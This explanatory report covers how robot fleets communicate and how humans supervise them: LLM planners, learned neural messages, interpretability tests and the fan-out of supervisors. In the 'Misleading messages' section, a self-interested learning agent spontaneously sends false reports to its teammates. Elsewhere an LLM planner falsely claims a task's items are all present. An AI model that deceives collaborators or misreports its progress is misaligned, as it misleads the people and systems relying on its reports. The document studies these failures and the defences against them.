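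Over 20 runs of each of six tabletop tasks, success ranged from 44 percent for packing groceries to 95 percent for sweeping a floor. A single model that planned for all the arms with full information succeeded in 50 to 100 percent of runs. When the agents learned from the checks only that a plan had failed, and not why, success at making a sandwich fell from 80 to 35 percent.

In the physical test, one robot arm and a person sorted blocks together. They succeeded in 17 of 20 runs when the person corrected the robot's mistakes and in 13 of 20 when the person did not. Most failures came from software that misidentified objects in the camera image. The robot's sentences were easy to understand, but some described the wrong blocks.

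*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to mixed teams that could include a drone, a fixed arm, a wheeled robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. The robots introduce themselves, propose ways to divide the work and vote for a leader. Each then chooses its own actions, and the group holds discussions at regular intervals. In simulated homes, teams of all four types completed 86 percent of tasks with unchanging conditions, compared with 56 percent for a central planner that used the same language model. Yu and colleagues also tested the system on real robots.

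This success required more computing. The four-robot teams used about 299,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, compared with 110,000 for the central planner. Outside the group discussions, each robot sent only about four messages per task. A person could easily read those 16 or so messages, but most of the tokens were instructions, histories and reasoning that the models processed separately.

Delay is a bigger obstacle to real-time use. On a small computer suitable for a robot, each call to the language model took 11 to 13 seconds on average. Robots can make their calls in parallel, so the wait doesn't grow in proportion to the team's size. This delay is acceptable when deciding which robot should search the kitchen, but far too long when deciding which one goes through a doorway first.

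More conversation brings diminishing returns. *Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (2026) raised the number of dialogue rounds in a sorting task from one to six. Message volume increased fivefold, but the success rate improved by only 44 percent. In *Bimanual Robot Manipulation via Multi-Agent In-Context Learning* (2026), adding conversation between the agents that controlled two arms used 3.4 times as many tokens as the basic method. *RoboTalk* (2026) found that having explicit instructions on when and how to communicate mattered more than being able to communicate.

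One way to avoid the delay is to use ordinary language only for the command. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) tests this approach in simulation and on physical robots. A person describes the task in a sentence, and a small model on board the robots then coordinates them in real time. A supervisor can read the command, but not necessarily the coordination that follows.

### The limits of readable messages

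The first difficulty is the number of messages. A fleet of 500 robots that follows VDA 5050 sends at least 1,000 state reports a minute, even if nothing happens. A robot can send another each time it passes a node or collects a load. A supervisor could understand any one of these reports but read only a tiny fraction of them.

Messages also tend to leave out the reasons for decisions. A VDA 5050 order has no field for why the software chose a route. When the software refuses a robot entry to a zone, its reply contains the request number and the word "REJECTED", but no explanation. If 40 robots receive this reply within a minute, the supervisor can't tell from the messages alone whether the zone is full, closed or affected by a software fault.

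A message can be clear and still be false. Yu and colleagues describe a run in which the central planner had to put a book, a fork and a bar of soap on a tray, but wrongly counted a tube of toothpaste towards the total. Once the soap was in place, the planner repeatedly told the robots to wait, at times claiming that every item was there. It looked for the fork too late, and the run ended without it.

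False reports can do more damage than missing ones. In *IndoorR2X* (2026), a language model plans for robots using reports from networked devices in a building. When the devices failed to detect things, the robots travelled further but succeeded as often as before. Incorrect status reports significantly reduced their success, because the planner could make errors it couldn't recover from.

It is harder to tell whether a robot's stated reasons are true. To train a small model for their robots, Yu and colleagues collected about 30,000 examples of decisions. For each one, they gave GPT-4o the correct action and asked it to write the reasoning behind it. Training on these explanations may help the small model choose well. It also teaches the model to give plausible reasons, but nothing in the method guarantees that those reasons determine its choices.

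Robots can also coordinate without sending any message. Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. One slows down, and the other detects this with its sensors and goes through first. The log contains two ordinary series of positions and no record of an agreement. If many robots learn to give way to whichever robot drives most aggressively, a supervisor who reads only messages won't find out.

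### Checking instead of reading

Programs can handle the volume because they can test every message against fixed rules, and they can also catch some false statements. In the toothpaste case, the planner's list of completed items included the toothpaste by step 9, ten steps before the planner began telling the robots to wait. A program that compared this list with the three items in the task would have found the mistake at once. Such a check needs a correct list, which is easy to supply for a tray of objects but much harder for an instruction such as "make the area safe".

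Software can also compare robots' messages with their motion. Under version 3.0 of VDA 5050, a robot that plans its own route reports its estimated arrival times at nearby points. If it is still four metres from a point ten seconds after the estimated time, either the estimate was wrong or something has delayed the robot, and software can raise an alarm. Motion data can also reveal coordination that takes place without messages, such as one type of robot always giving way to another.

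The comparison is weaker if the robot supplies both sets of data. A robot that has misjudged its position by two metres will report a path and a movement that agree but are both wrong. A ceiling camera or another robot's sensors would provide independent evidence.

Researchers can also compare a message with what the robot's software had recorded by the time the message was sent. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), a study of agents that plan with language models, uses the last snapshot each agent recorded of its surroundings before a message. A program could use such snapshots to find a robot that reports that a room is empty when it has never entered it. This would test the robot's factual statements but not its reasons.

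Summaries reduce what a person has to read, but they can introduce errors. In *DynaHMRC*, the leader combines the robots' progress reports into an updated plan, and a supervisor could read that plan instead of every message. But if the leader made the toothpaste mistake, the plan would repeat it in fluent prose. A summary that software calculates from the fields, such as "40 robots refused entry to zone 6 in the past minute", is less informative but easier to trust, especially if the supervisor can open the 40 messages behind it.

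## Messages robots learn for themselves

Engineers can also use learned communication, in which they link the robots' neural networks by radio, reward the team for completing its task, and let the training algorithm determine what each robot sends.

One advantage of learned messages is speed. In *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2019), simulated robots that exchanged them needed about 2 milliseconds to choose each move on a workstation. Learned messages are therefore fast enough for decisions where calling a language model would be too slow, such as which robot enters a junction first. Designers also don't need to know in advance what is worth sending. The drawback is that a supervisor sees only numbers in the log.

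### From sensor readings to actions

A robot that uses learned messages repeats a cycle many times a second. An encoder turns its sensor readings into a vector (a list of numbers), which the robot broadcasts. The robot then combines the vectors it receives with its own. Finally, a policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, converts the result into a movement.

A common design is the graph neural network (GNN), which treats robots as points and the radio links between them as lines. In one round of message passing, robot *i* updates its vector as follows:

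*h*<sub>*i*</sub>′ = *U*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *M*(*h*<sub>*i*</sub>, *h*<sub>*j*</sub>))

Here *h*<sub>*i*</sub> is the robot's own vector and *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is the message from neighbour *j*. The function *M* computes what each message contributes, Σ adds up the contributions of all the neighbours in range, and *U* combines the total with the robot's own vector. *M* and *U* contain numbers called weights, which are adjusted during training. Another round would carry information one link further but take more time.

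The sum works for any number of neighbours, so a network trained on a small team can run on a larger one. In the 2019 path-planning study, a network trained with 10 robots ran on a team of 60, although robots sometimes still blocked one another.

Suppose two robots approach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Robot A is empty and 2 metres away, while robot B has a load and is 3 metres away. Their encoder produces a vector of two numbers for each robot, one for nearness to the door and one for the load. *M* subtracts the neighbour's vector from the robot's own. *U* multiplies the two differences by the weights 1 and 0.5 and adds the results to get a score. A robot goes if its score is positive and waits if it is negative.

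| Step | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector it sends | (0.8, 0) | (0.7, 1) |
| Own vector minus neighbour's | (0.1, −1) | (−0.1, 1) |
| Score | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | −0.1 + 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Action | Waits | Goes |

Robot A gives way even though it is closer.

### How training produces a code

Training usually starts with random weights, so the first messages mean nothing. Suppose the second weight in the doorway example starts at zero. Robot A then scores 0.1 and goes first, while robot B, which is loaded, waits. If stopping a loaded robot delays the team more than stopping an unloaded one, the reward will be higher in trials where B happens to go first. Training therefore raises the second weight, and once that weight passes 0.1, A gives way. The algorithm adjusts the encoder in the same way, so the messages and the reactions to them develop together.

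This process doesn't require one number to stand for nearness and the other for load. If every number in the vectors changed sign, and the weights did too, the robots would make the same choices and earn the same reward. Training could also blend the two quantities across both numbers. Many different codes give identical performance, so an observer can't tell from a high score which code the robots use.

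Two papers from 2016 established the approach with deep neural networks. Training was circular because a sender earns a reward for a useful message only if the receiver already responds to it correctly, and the receiver can't learn to respond until the messages are useful. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem with differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL. During training, the sender's output feeds straight into the receiver's network as a decimal number. The algorithm can then calculate how a slightly different message would have changed the receiver's error and adjust the sender accordingly. After training, the agents (simulated robots or players) send only zeros and ones.

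One test was a riddle about prisoners who enter a room one at a time, in random order, and can leave a light switch on or off. They win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room. With three prisoners, the agents learned to record with the switch whether one or two had visited. With four prisoners, the version of DIAL in which all agents shared one network did better than agents that learned their messages by trial and error.

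*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which each agent receives the average of the other agents' vectors. The paper tested it on a simulated road junction with up to ten cars, each of which could see only the cells around it. A run of 40 steps counted as a failure if any cars collided. The simplest type of network failed in 20.6 percent of runs without communication and 2.2 percent with it. Without communication, a network with memory failed in only 9.4 percent of runs, so part of the benefit came from making up for a weak controller. On a harder map with four linked junctions, communication reduced failures only from 26.9 to 22.5 percent.

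### From simulation to real robots

In *A Framework for Real-World Multi-Robot Systems Running Decentralized GNN-Based Policies*, Blumenkamp, Morad and colleagues (2021) put a graph neural network (GNN) policy on physical robots. Each robot ran the policy itself and sent messages directly to the others. Five wheeled robots had to pass through a narrow gap and line up on the other side. Each had its own goal and received its own position from an external tracking system, but it could get information about the others only from their messages.

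The researchers moved the same policy out of simulation in stages, with 192 runs at each stage. A run succeeded if every robot reached its goal without a collision.

| Where the policy ran | Successful runs | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95.8% | 6.3 s |
| Real robots, one central computer | 90.1% | 9.1 s |
| Real robots, separate programs on one computer | 85.9% | 9.1 s |
| On board, messages through a router | 59.4% | 9.8 s |
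| On board, direct radio | 70.3% | 9.9 s |

Performance dropped most when the robots sent messages to each other by radio. Blumenkamp and colleagues attribute the slower times mostly to how the real robots move, and the extra collisions to late messages. After they tuned the direct radio link, it delivered about 84 percent of messages within 20 milliseconds and lost the rest. With the default settings and 200 messages a second, it delivered 44 percent.

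Letting every robot receive messages from all the others reduced success from 70.3 to 66.7 percent. The researchers had expected a decrease, because the policy had not been trained with such large neighbourhoods. The gap is only about seven runs in 192, so chance could also explain it. Varying the radio range at random lowered success further, to 62.5 percent.

Later systems have used more robots and tolerated longer delays. *A Scalable Multi-Robot Framework for Decentralized and Asynchronous Perception-Action-Communication Loops* (2023) ran a GNN policy on 20 real drones, and on 100 in simulation, to spread them over an area according to the importance of each part. In *Graph Neural Planning and Predictive Control for Multi-Robot Communication-Constrained Unlabeled Motion Planning* (2026), Goarin, Zhou and Loianno flew drones that divided up a set of destinations. Their system tolerated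 message delays of up to 200 milliseconds. The learned network only generates intermediate goals, and a conventional controller on each drone plans a safe path to them, so a late or misread message is more likely to cause a detour than a crash.

*Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2025) also tested the loss of a robot, using two small drones that chased a third around obstacles. When the researchers disabled one pursuer partway through, the other switched from blocking to direct pursuit without retraining. But the policy used an estimate of the whole scene, so the result shows more about how GNNs handle changing teams than about how messages work over a poor radio link.

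### Messages that inform and messages that matter

If robots can perform well with many different codes, people have to test what the messages do. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties that are easy to confuse: *positive signalling*, where a message depends on what the sender saw or is about to do, and *positive listening*, where a message changes what the receiver does.

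Researchers found that agents can learn to send informative messages even when the recipients don't use them. Two agents played a simple game in which both could see the payoffs, which changed at random each round. Before acting, they exchanged symbols. The symbols matched the senders' next actions so well that the agents seemed to be announcing their intentions. The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery. The delivered messages couldn't have helped anyone, but the link between the symbol an agent sent and its own next action was about as strong as before (0.198, compared with 0.202 in the original experiment).

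The link was a by-product of using one network to produce both the action and the message, which let information about the action leak into the message. When the researchers used separate networks, the score fell to 0.028. They also changed the messages in 1,000 test games with the original agents. The change had practically no effect on the receiver in 89 percent of the games with two actions per player and in almost all of those with eight.

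*Latent Telepathy* describes a case in which a message's effect had nothing to do with its meaning. A scout robot could see which of two corridors was blocked, and a navigator robot had to choose one. When an early version failed, the researchers replaced the scout's message with a single bit that always identified the blocked corridor correctly. The navigator still entered the same corridor every time. Yet flipping the bit changed its steering, and its success rate fell from 100 to 41 percent. An investigator who read "left corridor blocked" in the log would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the navigator's behaviour.

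The navigator came to use the bit for something else because the training data contained no examples in which the bit could have guided the choice of corridor. Reaching the other corridor took about 30 consecutive sideways steps, which random exploration almost never produced. The researchers solved this by making the route a single decision at the start of each run.

A program can test directly whether a robot is listening by changing only the message it receives, keeping the rest of its situation fixed, and comparing the resulting actions. In the doorway example, changing B's message from "loaded" to "empty" raises A's score from −0.4 to 0.1, so A goes instead of waiting. But if B were 9 metres from the door, A would go whatever B was carrying. Because a message can affect the action in some situations but not others, a fair test has to cover many situations.

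Removing the messages is a less reliable test. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking a communication system by removing, delaying, corrupting or restricting its messages. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail without messages simply because it was never trained without them, even if the messages contained nothing useful. Replacing a message with another that the robot could plausibly have received avoids this problem. Removal and delay tests still show how a fleet would cope with a bad radio link.

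### Misleading messages

A receiver that responds to messages can be misled by them. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated teams to cooperate. They then replaced one member with an agent that earned rewards only for itself, and trained only that agent. In one task, six agents had to visit every cell of a map, and each earned a reward for every cell it reached first.

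The self-interested agent learned to send false information about where it had been. Its average reward was 104 when its messages reached the others and 46 when they did not. The other agents' average fell from 67 in the original team to 46. Nobody had rewarded the agent for deception, and misleading messages appeared only when agents competed for the same resource.

The researchers identified the false content with an interpreter, a program trained to use an agent's message to reconstruct what that agent sees. The cooperative agents' messages matched their real surroundings, but the self-interested agent's did not. When the rest of the team continued training alongside the self-interested agent, their average recovered to 61 and its average dropped to 33. This remedy works only if the self-interested agent is available to train against.

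*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) tests a defence that doesn't require this. Nearby agents observe overlapping areas, so their messages should agree. Each agent estimates how likely a neighbour's message is to be truthful, given the other messages and everyone's relative position. It then multiplies the neighbour's contribution to the GNN's sum by this estimate, so a message it judges unlikely to be truthful has little effect.

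In a classification task with six agents, accuracy was normally 75 percent. One misleading agent reduced it to 50 percent, and the filter restored it to 75. Accuracy reached only 64 percent with the filter when the misleading agent had been trained with full knowledge of how the filter worked. When Mitchell and colleagues repeated the map-covering task, the misleading agent cut the area the team covered early on to 64 percent of normal. With the filter, the team covered 92 percent of the normal area, or 80 percent against the fully informed agent.

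The filter barely reduced the performance of honest teams. A simpler defence, which took the median of the messages instead of their sum, reduced an honest team's coverage to 71 percent because it also discarded useful messages. But the filter has to be set for a maximum number of misleading agents. In a test with eight agents, two of them misleading, accuracy was 75 percent when the filter allowed for two and 58 percent when it allowed for only one.

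Comparing neighbours cannot expose a false message about something that only the sender can see, such as a blocked corridor around a corner, because no other robot can contradict it. This weakness is hard to avoid because such messages are the most valuable. The comparison would also miss a software fault that made every robot send the same wrong information.

Robots in a single company's fleet normally train for a shared reward, so they are less likely to develop misleading messages. The danger is greater where competing companies' vehicles use learned messages to negotiate for space on a road or in a loading area.

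### Making learned messages legible

Researchers have tried to make learned messages understandable by restricting their form, limiting how much information they carry, decoding them afterwards or training them to resemble human language.

Restricting robots to a small set of discrete symbols gives people messages they can list and count. In CommNet's junction test, however, 15.8 percent of runs failed with symbols, compared with 2.2 percent with vectors. Part of that gap may come from the training method, since the version with symbols had to learn by trial and error. DIAL avoided trial and error by training with decimal numbers and switching to bits afterwards.

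People also learn symbols more easily when the symbols have some structure. In *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*, Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) found that human partners learned agents' symbols faster and better when the symbols were built around learned prototypes than when they had no relation to one another. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) combined a communication game with training agents to label images, so that many symbols corresponded to ordinary words. To test the result, the researchers showed people two pictures and the agent's word.

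*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts rules about meaning from agents' messages. It also notes that researchers have not yet extensively studied how to interpret such messages.

An information bottleneck limits how much a message can carry, in the hope that only the essentials remain. DIAL creates one by adding random noise to messages during training. The noise hides small differences between numbers, so the agents learn to use values that are far apart. At the noise level used in most of the tests, a message could reliably carry about one bit. This did not reduce performance, and Foerster and colleagues found the noise essential for successful training. They worked out the three-prisoner code by drawing a decision tree from 1,000 runs. Even a short message can be unclear, because the same switch position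 could mean something else in a team trained separately, and a code for 50 robots would be far harder to draw.

A probe is a small program that learns to predict a known fact from a message, such as whether an obstacle is present. Using one doesn't change the robots. In *Latent Telepathy*, software decoded the obstacle correctly from a physical robot's camera in all 102 live decisions, but the test covered only the encoder, and the two robots did not coordinate by radio. A probe can find only what people have thought to look for. It can show that a message contains information (signalling), but not whether the receiver uses it (listening).

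Training messages to resemble human language requires more preparation. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, first had language models carry out the team task while describing their situation in English. This produced a collection of sentences, each linked to what an agent saw and did. They then trained smaller agents for team reward, with an extra penalty whenever a message differed from the matching sentence:

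penalty = 1 − cos(*message*, *sentence*)

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. If a message is (3, 4) and the sentence's vector is (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 and the penalty is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the vectors are at right angles, the penalty is 1. To translate a message, software finds the sentence whose vector is closest to the message.

Li and colleagues report that this maintained task performance, made communication emerge sooner, and let agents work with teammates they had not trained with. These results suggest that the messages follow a common language, but they don't measure how quickly a busy supervisor would understand them. The translation can also mislead, because a search for the closest sentence always finds one, even if no available sentence expresses what the message means. A supervisor should therefore see how close the match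 was, since a sentence matched at a similarity of 0.4 reads as fluently as one matched at 0.96.

More recently, researchers have tried to reduce the trade-offs. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to produce and interpret descriptions of what they observe. These agents outperformed others that invented their own codes, and they adapted better to new partners. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, describe a conflict between performance, efficiency and human understanding. Their method compresses messages into discrete symbols and uses examples from a language model to align these symbols with human concepts.

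### When a readable message does as well

Learned messages are easiest to justify when the useful information is hard to put into fields. In *Latent Telepathy*'s final simulated test, the scout sent a compact vector that summarised its camera image. The navigator then took the clear corridor in 99.7 percent of runs, compared with 49.6 percent without a message. Sending the scout's position or planned path did not help, because neither reveals an obstacle. Sending the full camera image used 186 times as much bandwidth and worked less reliably.

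However, a single bit that identified the blocked corridor worked as well as the vector. Designers who know which fact matters can put it in a readable field. The vector is more useful when they can't predict whether the scout will find a blocked corridor, a spill or a person on the floor. A fleet could use both, with fields for the facts its designers expect and a vector for anything else.

Learned messages don't always save bandwidth either. In CommNet's junction test, a car's position, route and identity would fit in about 14 bits: eight for one of at most 196 cells, two for one of three routes and four to tell ten cars apart. The learned vector had 50 numbers, or 1,600 bits at the usual 32 bits each. Sukhbaatar and colleagues compared CommNet with silent cars, cars that used learned symbols and one large network for all the cars, but not with cars that broadcast those 14 bits. Blumenkamp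 and colleagues' five robots likewise encoded only their positions, predicted positions and goals, which would fit easily in labelled fields. Both experiments show that communication helps, but not that the messages had to be unreadable.

Training can also save bandwidth by teaching robots when to communicate. *Communication-Aware Heterogeneous Graph Learning for Decentralized Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) lets robots request updates that bear on their next decisions. This improved performance most in larger teams and under tighter communication limits. The same idea could work with readable messages, since a robot can learn when to ask even if people define the questions and answers.

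Robots that communicate in sentences are also becoming more practical. *RoboTalk* trained small models, intended to run on the robots themselves, on 7,950 examples of kitchen tasks. Their success rate on unfamiliar tasks was 77 percent, compared with about 2 percent for models without this training. For decisions that can wait several seconds, these results weaken the case for a code that people can't read.

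Retraining the encoder may change what the same numbers mean in a learned message, so probes built for the old code may give wrong answers. *Latent Telepathy* avoids this by training the encoder first, without any reward for the task, and then freezing it for every robot. An operator who retrains the encoder would need to store each version with its logs so that investigators could decode old messages.

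### Can a readable side channel be trusted?

An operator might keep the learned messages and have each robot also send a plain description for the supervisor. The experiment by Lowe and colleagues is a reason for caution, because a description can match what its sender does while the other robots act entirely on the learned messages. The description might still help a supervisor predict the sender's next move, but it would not explain why the other robots reacted as they did. If nothing in training rewards accurate descriptions, they could also stop matching the sender's behaviour in unfamiliar situations, when a supervisor would most need them.

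A readable message is better evidence if the robots have to rely on it. If the description is the only message a robot receives, an engineer can change "door blocked" to "door clear" in a simulation and see whether the robot takes a different route. If it does, the message the supervisor reads affects the robot's decisions. If the robot receives both words and numbers, the engineer would have to change each separately to find out which one the robot follows.

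This still doesn't guarantee that the words keep their ordinary meaning. Li and colleagues note that the protocols agents learn can drift away from human language. If "clear" came to mean "clear enough for a small robot", the fleet might perform well while its supervisor misread its reports. Engineers would need to check the words against independent measurements after each round of retraining, even if the fleet's performance had not changed.

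## How many robots one person can supervise

Even when a fleet's messages are clear, a supervisor has time to follow only some of its robots. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise effectively. Fan-out depends on how long each robot can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it needs when it can't.

### The fan-out formula

A robot usually becomes less effective the longer its operator ignores it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot that drives in the direction its operator sets until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it performs acceptably without human attention, and its interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working properly again.

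Suppose a robot works alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help. It takes up 10 of every 70 seconds, or one seventh of a person's time, so one person can supervise seven such robots. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

The "+ 1" counts the robot that the supervisor has just helped. While that robot works alone for 60 seconds, the supervisor can help six others for 10 seconds each, then return to the first when it needs help again.

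In this schedule no robot ever waits. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the formula, because a robot may need help while the person is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 10 seconds for the supervisor, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4 (60 ÷ 20 + 1).

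Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays with 12 people, mostly trainee or serving military officers, who each supervised four drones in a simulated attack on air defences. The drones flew their planned routes, and the operators changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds because the operator was dealing with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. In the busier of two half-hour sessions, unnoticed problems caused 72 percent of the delay.

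Including the delays reduced the predicted number of robots per operator by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that faster controls would have removed only a small part of the delay.

### Where the formula breaks down

The basic formula applies to robots that work independently, do similar tasks and need help at a steady rate, but real requests come in bursts. With seven robots, the supervisor in the example is busy all the time, so if two robots need help at once, one has to wait and the delay carries over to the next request. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Five robots would take up 71 percent of the supervisor's time, so a cautious limit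 would be four.

Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots to choose one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. Checking takes longer as the fleet grows. If it adds half a second for every robot, a supervisor with six robots needs 13 seconds per interaction. Helping the other five then takes 65 seconds, which is longer than a robot can work alone. The limit falls to five robots, even though each robot can work alone for as long as before.

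It is also difficult to measure neglect time in advance. Olsen and Wood first did this by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing it until it got stuck. The results were consistently too high. People supervising the robots stepped in early if they saw one heading for a dead end, and they often gave robots short, safe goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues point out in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010) that the usual model ignores false alarms, which also take up time.

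A high fan-out doesn't guarantee good results. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach an obstacle, so a person can leave it alone for longer, but it also takes longer to reach its goal. Extra robots may also have nothing useful to do. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people search five simulated buildings for bombs with six robots, either alone or in pairs. Those who worked alone kept an average of 3.5 robots active, compared with 2.2 for each member of a pair. In a harder version with eight more robots that cleared mines, members of pairs answered 42 percent more questions on a side task than people working alone and reported less mental effort. But a pair found only about 30 mines, compared with 28 for one person, apparently because the remaining mines were hard to find.

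The formula is therefore best used as an upper limit, though performance doesn't suddenly collapse beyond it. Sycara and Lewis note in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams* that, in experiments, each robot's performance declines smoothly as the team grows.

### Commanding a group

Coordination breaks the assumption that robots are independent. Sycara and Lewis give the example of two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner forward, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it, and then the first needs attention again. Neither robot has a neglect time of its own, because each one's need for help depends on what the other has done. The operator's work can also grow faster than the number of robots. Ten robots form 45 pairs that might get in each other's way, and 20 robots form 190.

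If the robots can coordinate themselves, the supervisor can command them as a group. Drawing a search area on a map takes the same effort for ten robots as for a thousand, so the fan-out formula doesn't limit this kind of command. But the group can only do what its designers prepared it for, and the supervisor may still have to deal with individual robots that fail. Suppose each of 200 robots needs 30 seconds of individual help once every 100 minutes. The supervisor then gets an average of two requests a minute, which take up all of their time even if a single command directs the whole fleet.

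People can still help a group of robots that coordinates itself. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, 32 people guided a simulated swarm that gathered information from random locations. They could select robots on a screen and switch them between simple behaviours, or place beacons that influenced any robots nearby. An algorithm designed for the task did better than the people in open spaces, but people who selected groups of robots did better than the algorithm in spaces with many obstacles or walls.

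### When a swarm needs to be left alone

Independent robots perform worse when their supervisor neglects them, but a swarm may improve for a while. After a command, its robots need time to agree on a direction or settle into a formation, and a second command can disrupt this. Researchers call the benefit of waiting "neglect benevolence."

Suppose a supervisor orders three robots in a line to head north, but they set off at different angles because of errors in sensing direction. Every two seconds, each robot averages its heading with its neighbours', as the three drones in the earlier example did with their speeds. The table gives the robots' headings in degrees east of north, with negative numbers for west.

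| Seconds after command | First robot | Middle robot | Third robot | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −40 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| 2 | −15 | 10 | 35 | 50 |
| 4 | −2.5 | 10 | 22.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 10 | 16.25 | 12.5 |

At two seconds, the group still looks disordered, so a supervisor might reasonably repeat the order. Each robot would then turn back to its own mistaken estimate of north, and the spread would return to 100 degrees. Repeating the order every two seconds would keep the robots from ever lining up. If the supervisor waits, they settle on a shared heading of 10 degrees, which is slightly wrong but keeps them together.

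*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) tested the idea with 21 people, who each guided 40 simulated robots around a 100-metre square to find targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the group together helped. The robots averaged their headings every two seconds, as in the example, and each new order brought back their errors. Each person did the task with no delay, with a 10-second delay in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

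| Condition | Heading commands | Connectivity score | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

The connectivity score is higher when the robots have more links to their neighbours and are less likely to split up. People who had to wait 20 seconds to see the result of an order gave fewer orders, and their swarms stayed better connected. This is indirect evidence for the theory, because the experiment varied the delay, not how long people left the swarm alone. The better-connected swarms also found fewer targets, so any benefit from being left alone did not make up for the delay.

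Participants could also order the robots to keep a set distance from one another. Those who gave this order most often had better-connected swarms, but the swarms strayed further from the intended heading. Those who gave it least often let more of their swarms agree on a heading, but covered less ground. Both groups found similar numbers of targets. The right time to intervene therefore depends on what the supervisor wants to improve. However, a swarm heading for people needs a stop command whether or not it has settled.

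### One commander and about 100 robots

The most ambitious field test of group command took place in November 2021, during the last exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer the question in their title with "Yes!" They studied two commanders who took turns directing small drones and wheeled robots around a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Both had helped develop the system and worked on the project for four years.

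The robots had to search the town for printed codes that stood for clues, enemies and bombs, then find and secure a target. The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature 3D model of the town. Before each mission, the team built a plan from preset group tactics, such as surveying a building. The commander started each phase of the plan and added tactics as information came in. Software could choose suitable robots near the target, and the robots planned their own routes. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and adjusts it slightly.

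The study has data from 12 shifts. Three had one commander and between 81 and 93 physical robots, with virtual robots added. Four more had one commander and between 27 and 74 physical robots. Rain forced another four indoors, where the commanders directed only virtual robots. The remaining shift had 140 physical robots but two commanders. In these shifts, a single commander reached 100 robots only when virtual ones were included. The robots also weren't all moving at once. On 16 November, when 91 physical robots were available, the commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes.

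To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm converted the data into a workload score, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) showed overload, and they occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Both commanders also rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's scores.

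Some periods were harder than the average suggests. Important visitors watched the start of the shift on 16 November, so the commander launched as many robots as possible and tried to free those that blocked one another. In those 35 minutes, 16 percent of the estimates showed overload. The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the commander was trying to give orders to just 30 virtual robots after the radio network had repeatedly failed. Faulty equipment could evidently overload a commander more than a large swarm did.

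Later that day, in strong winds, some of the drones began to fall almost as soon as they launched. The commander's display wasn't receiving the robots' positions, so the commander couldn't see the problem there, however light the workload. The commander started recalling the drones only after the team restored the data, about six minutes after the launch. The other commander said "We were flying blind" about a separate occasion, when the team kept giving orders even though the data was at least half a minute old.

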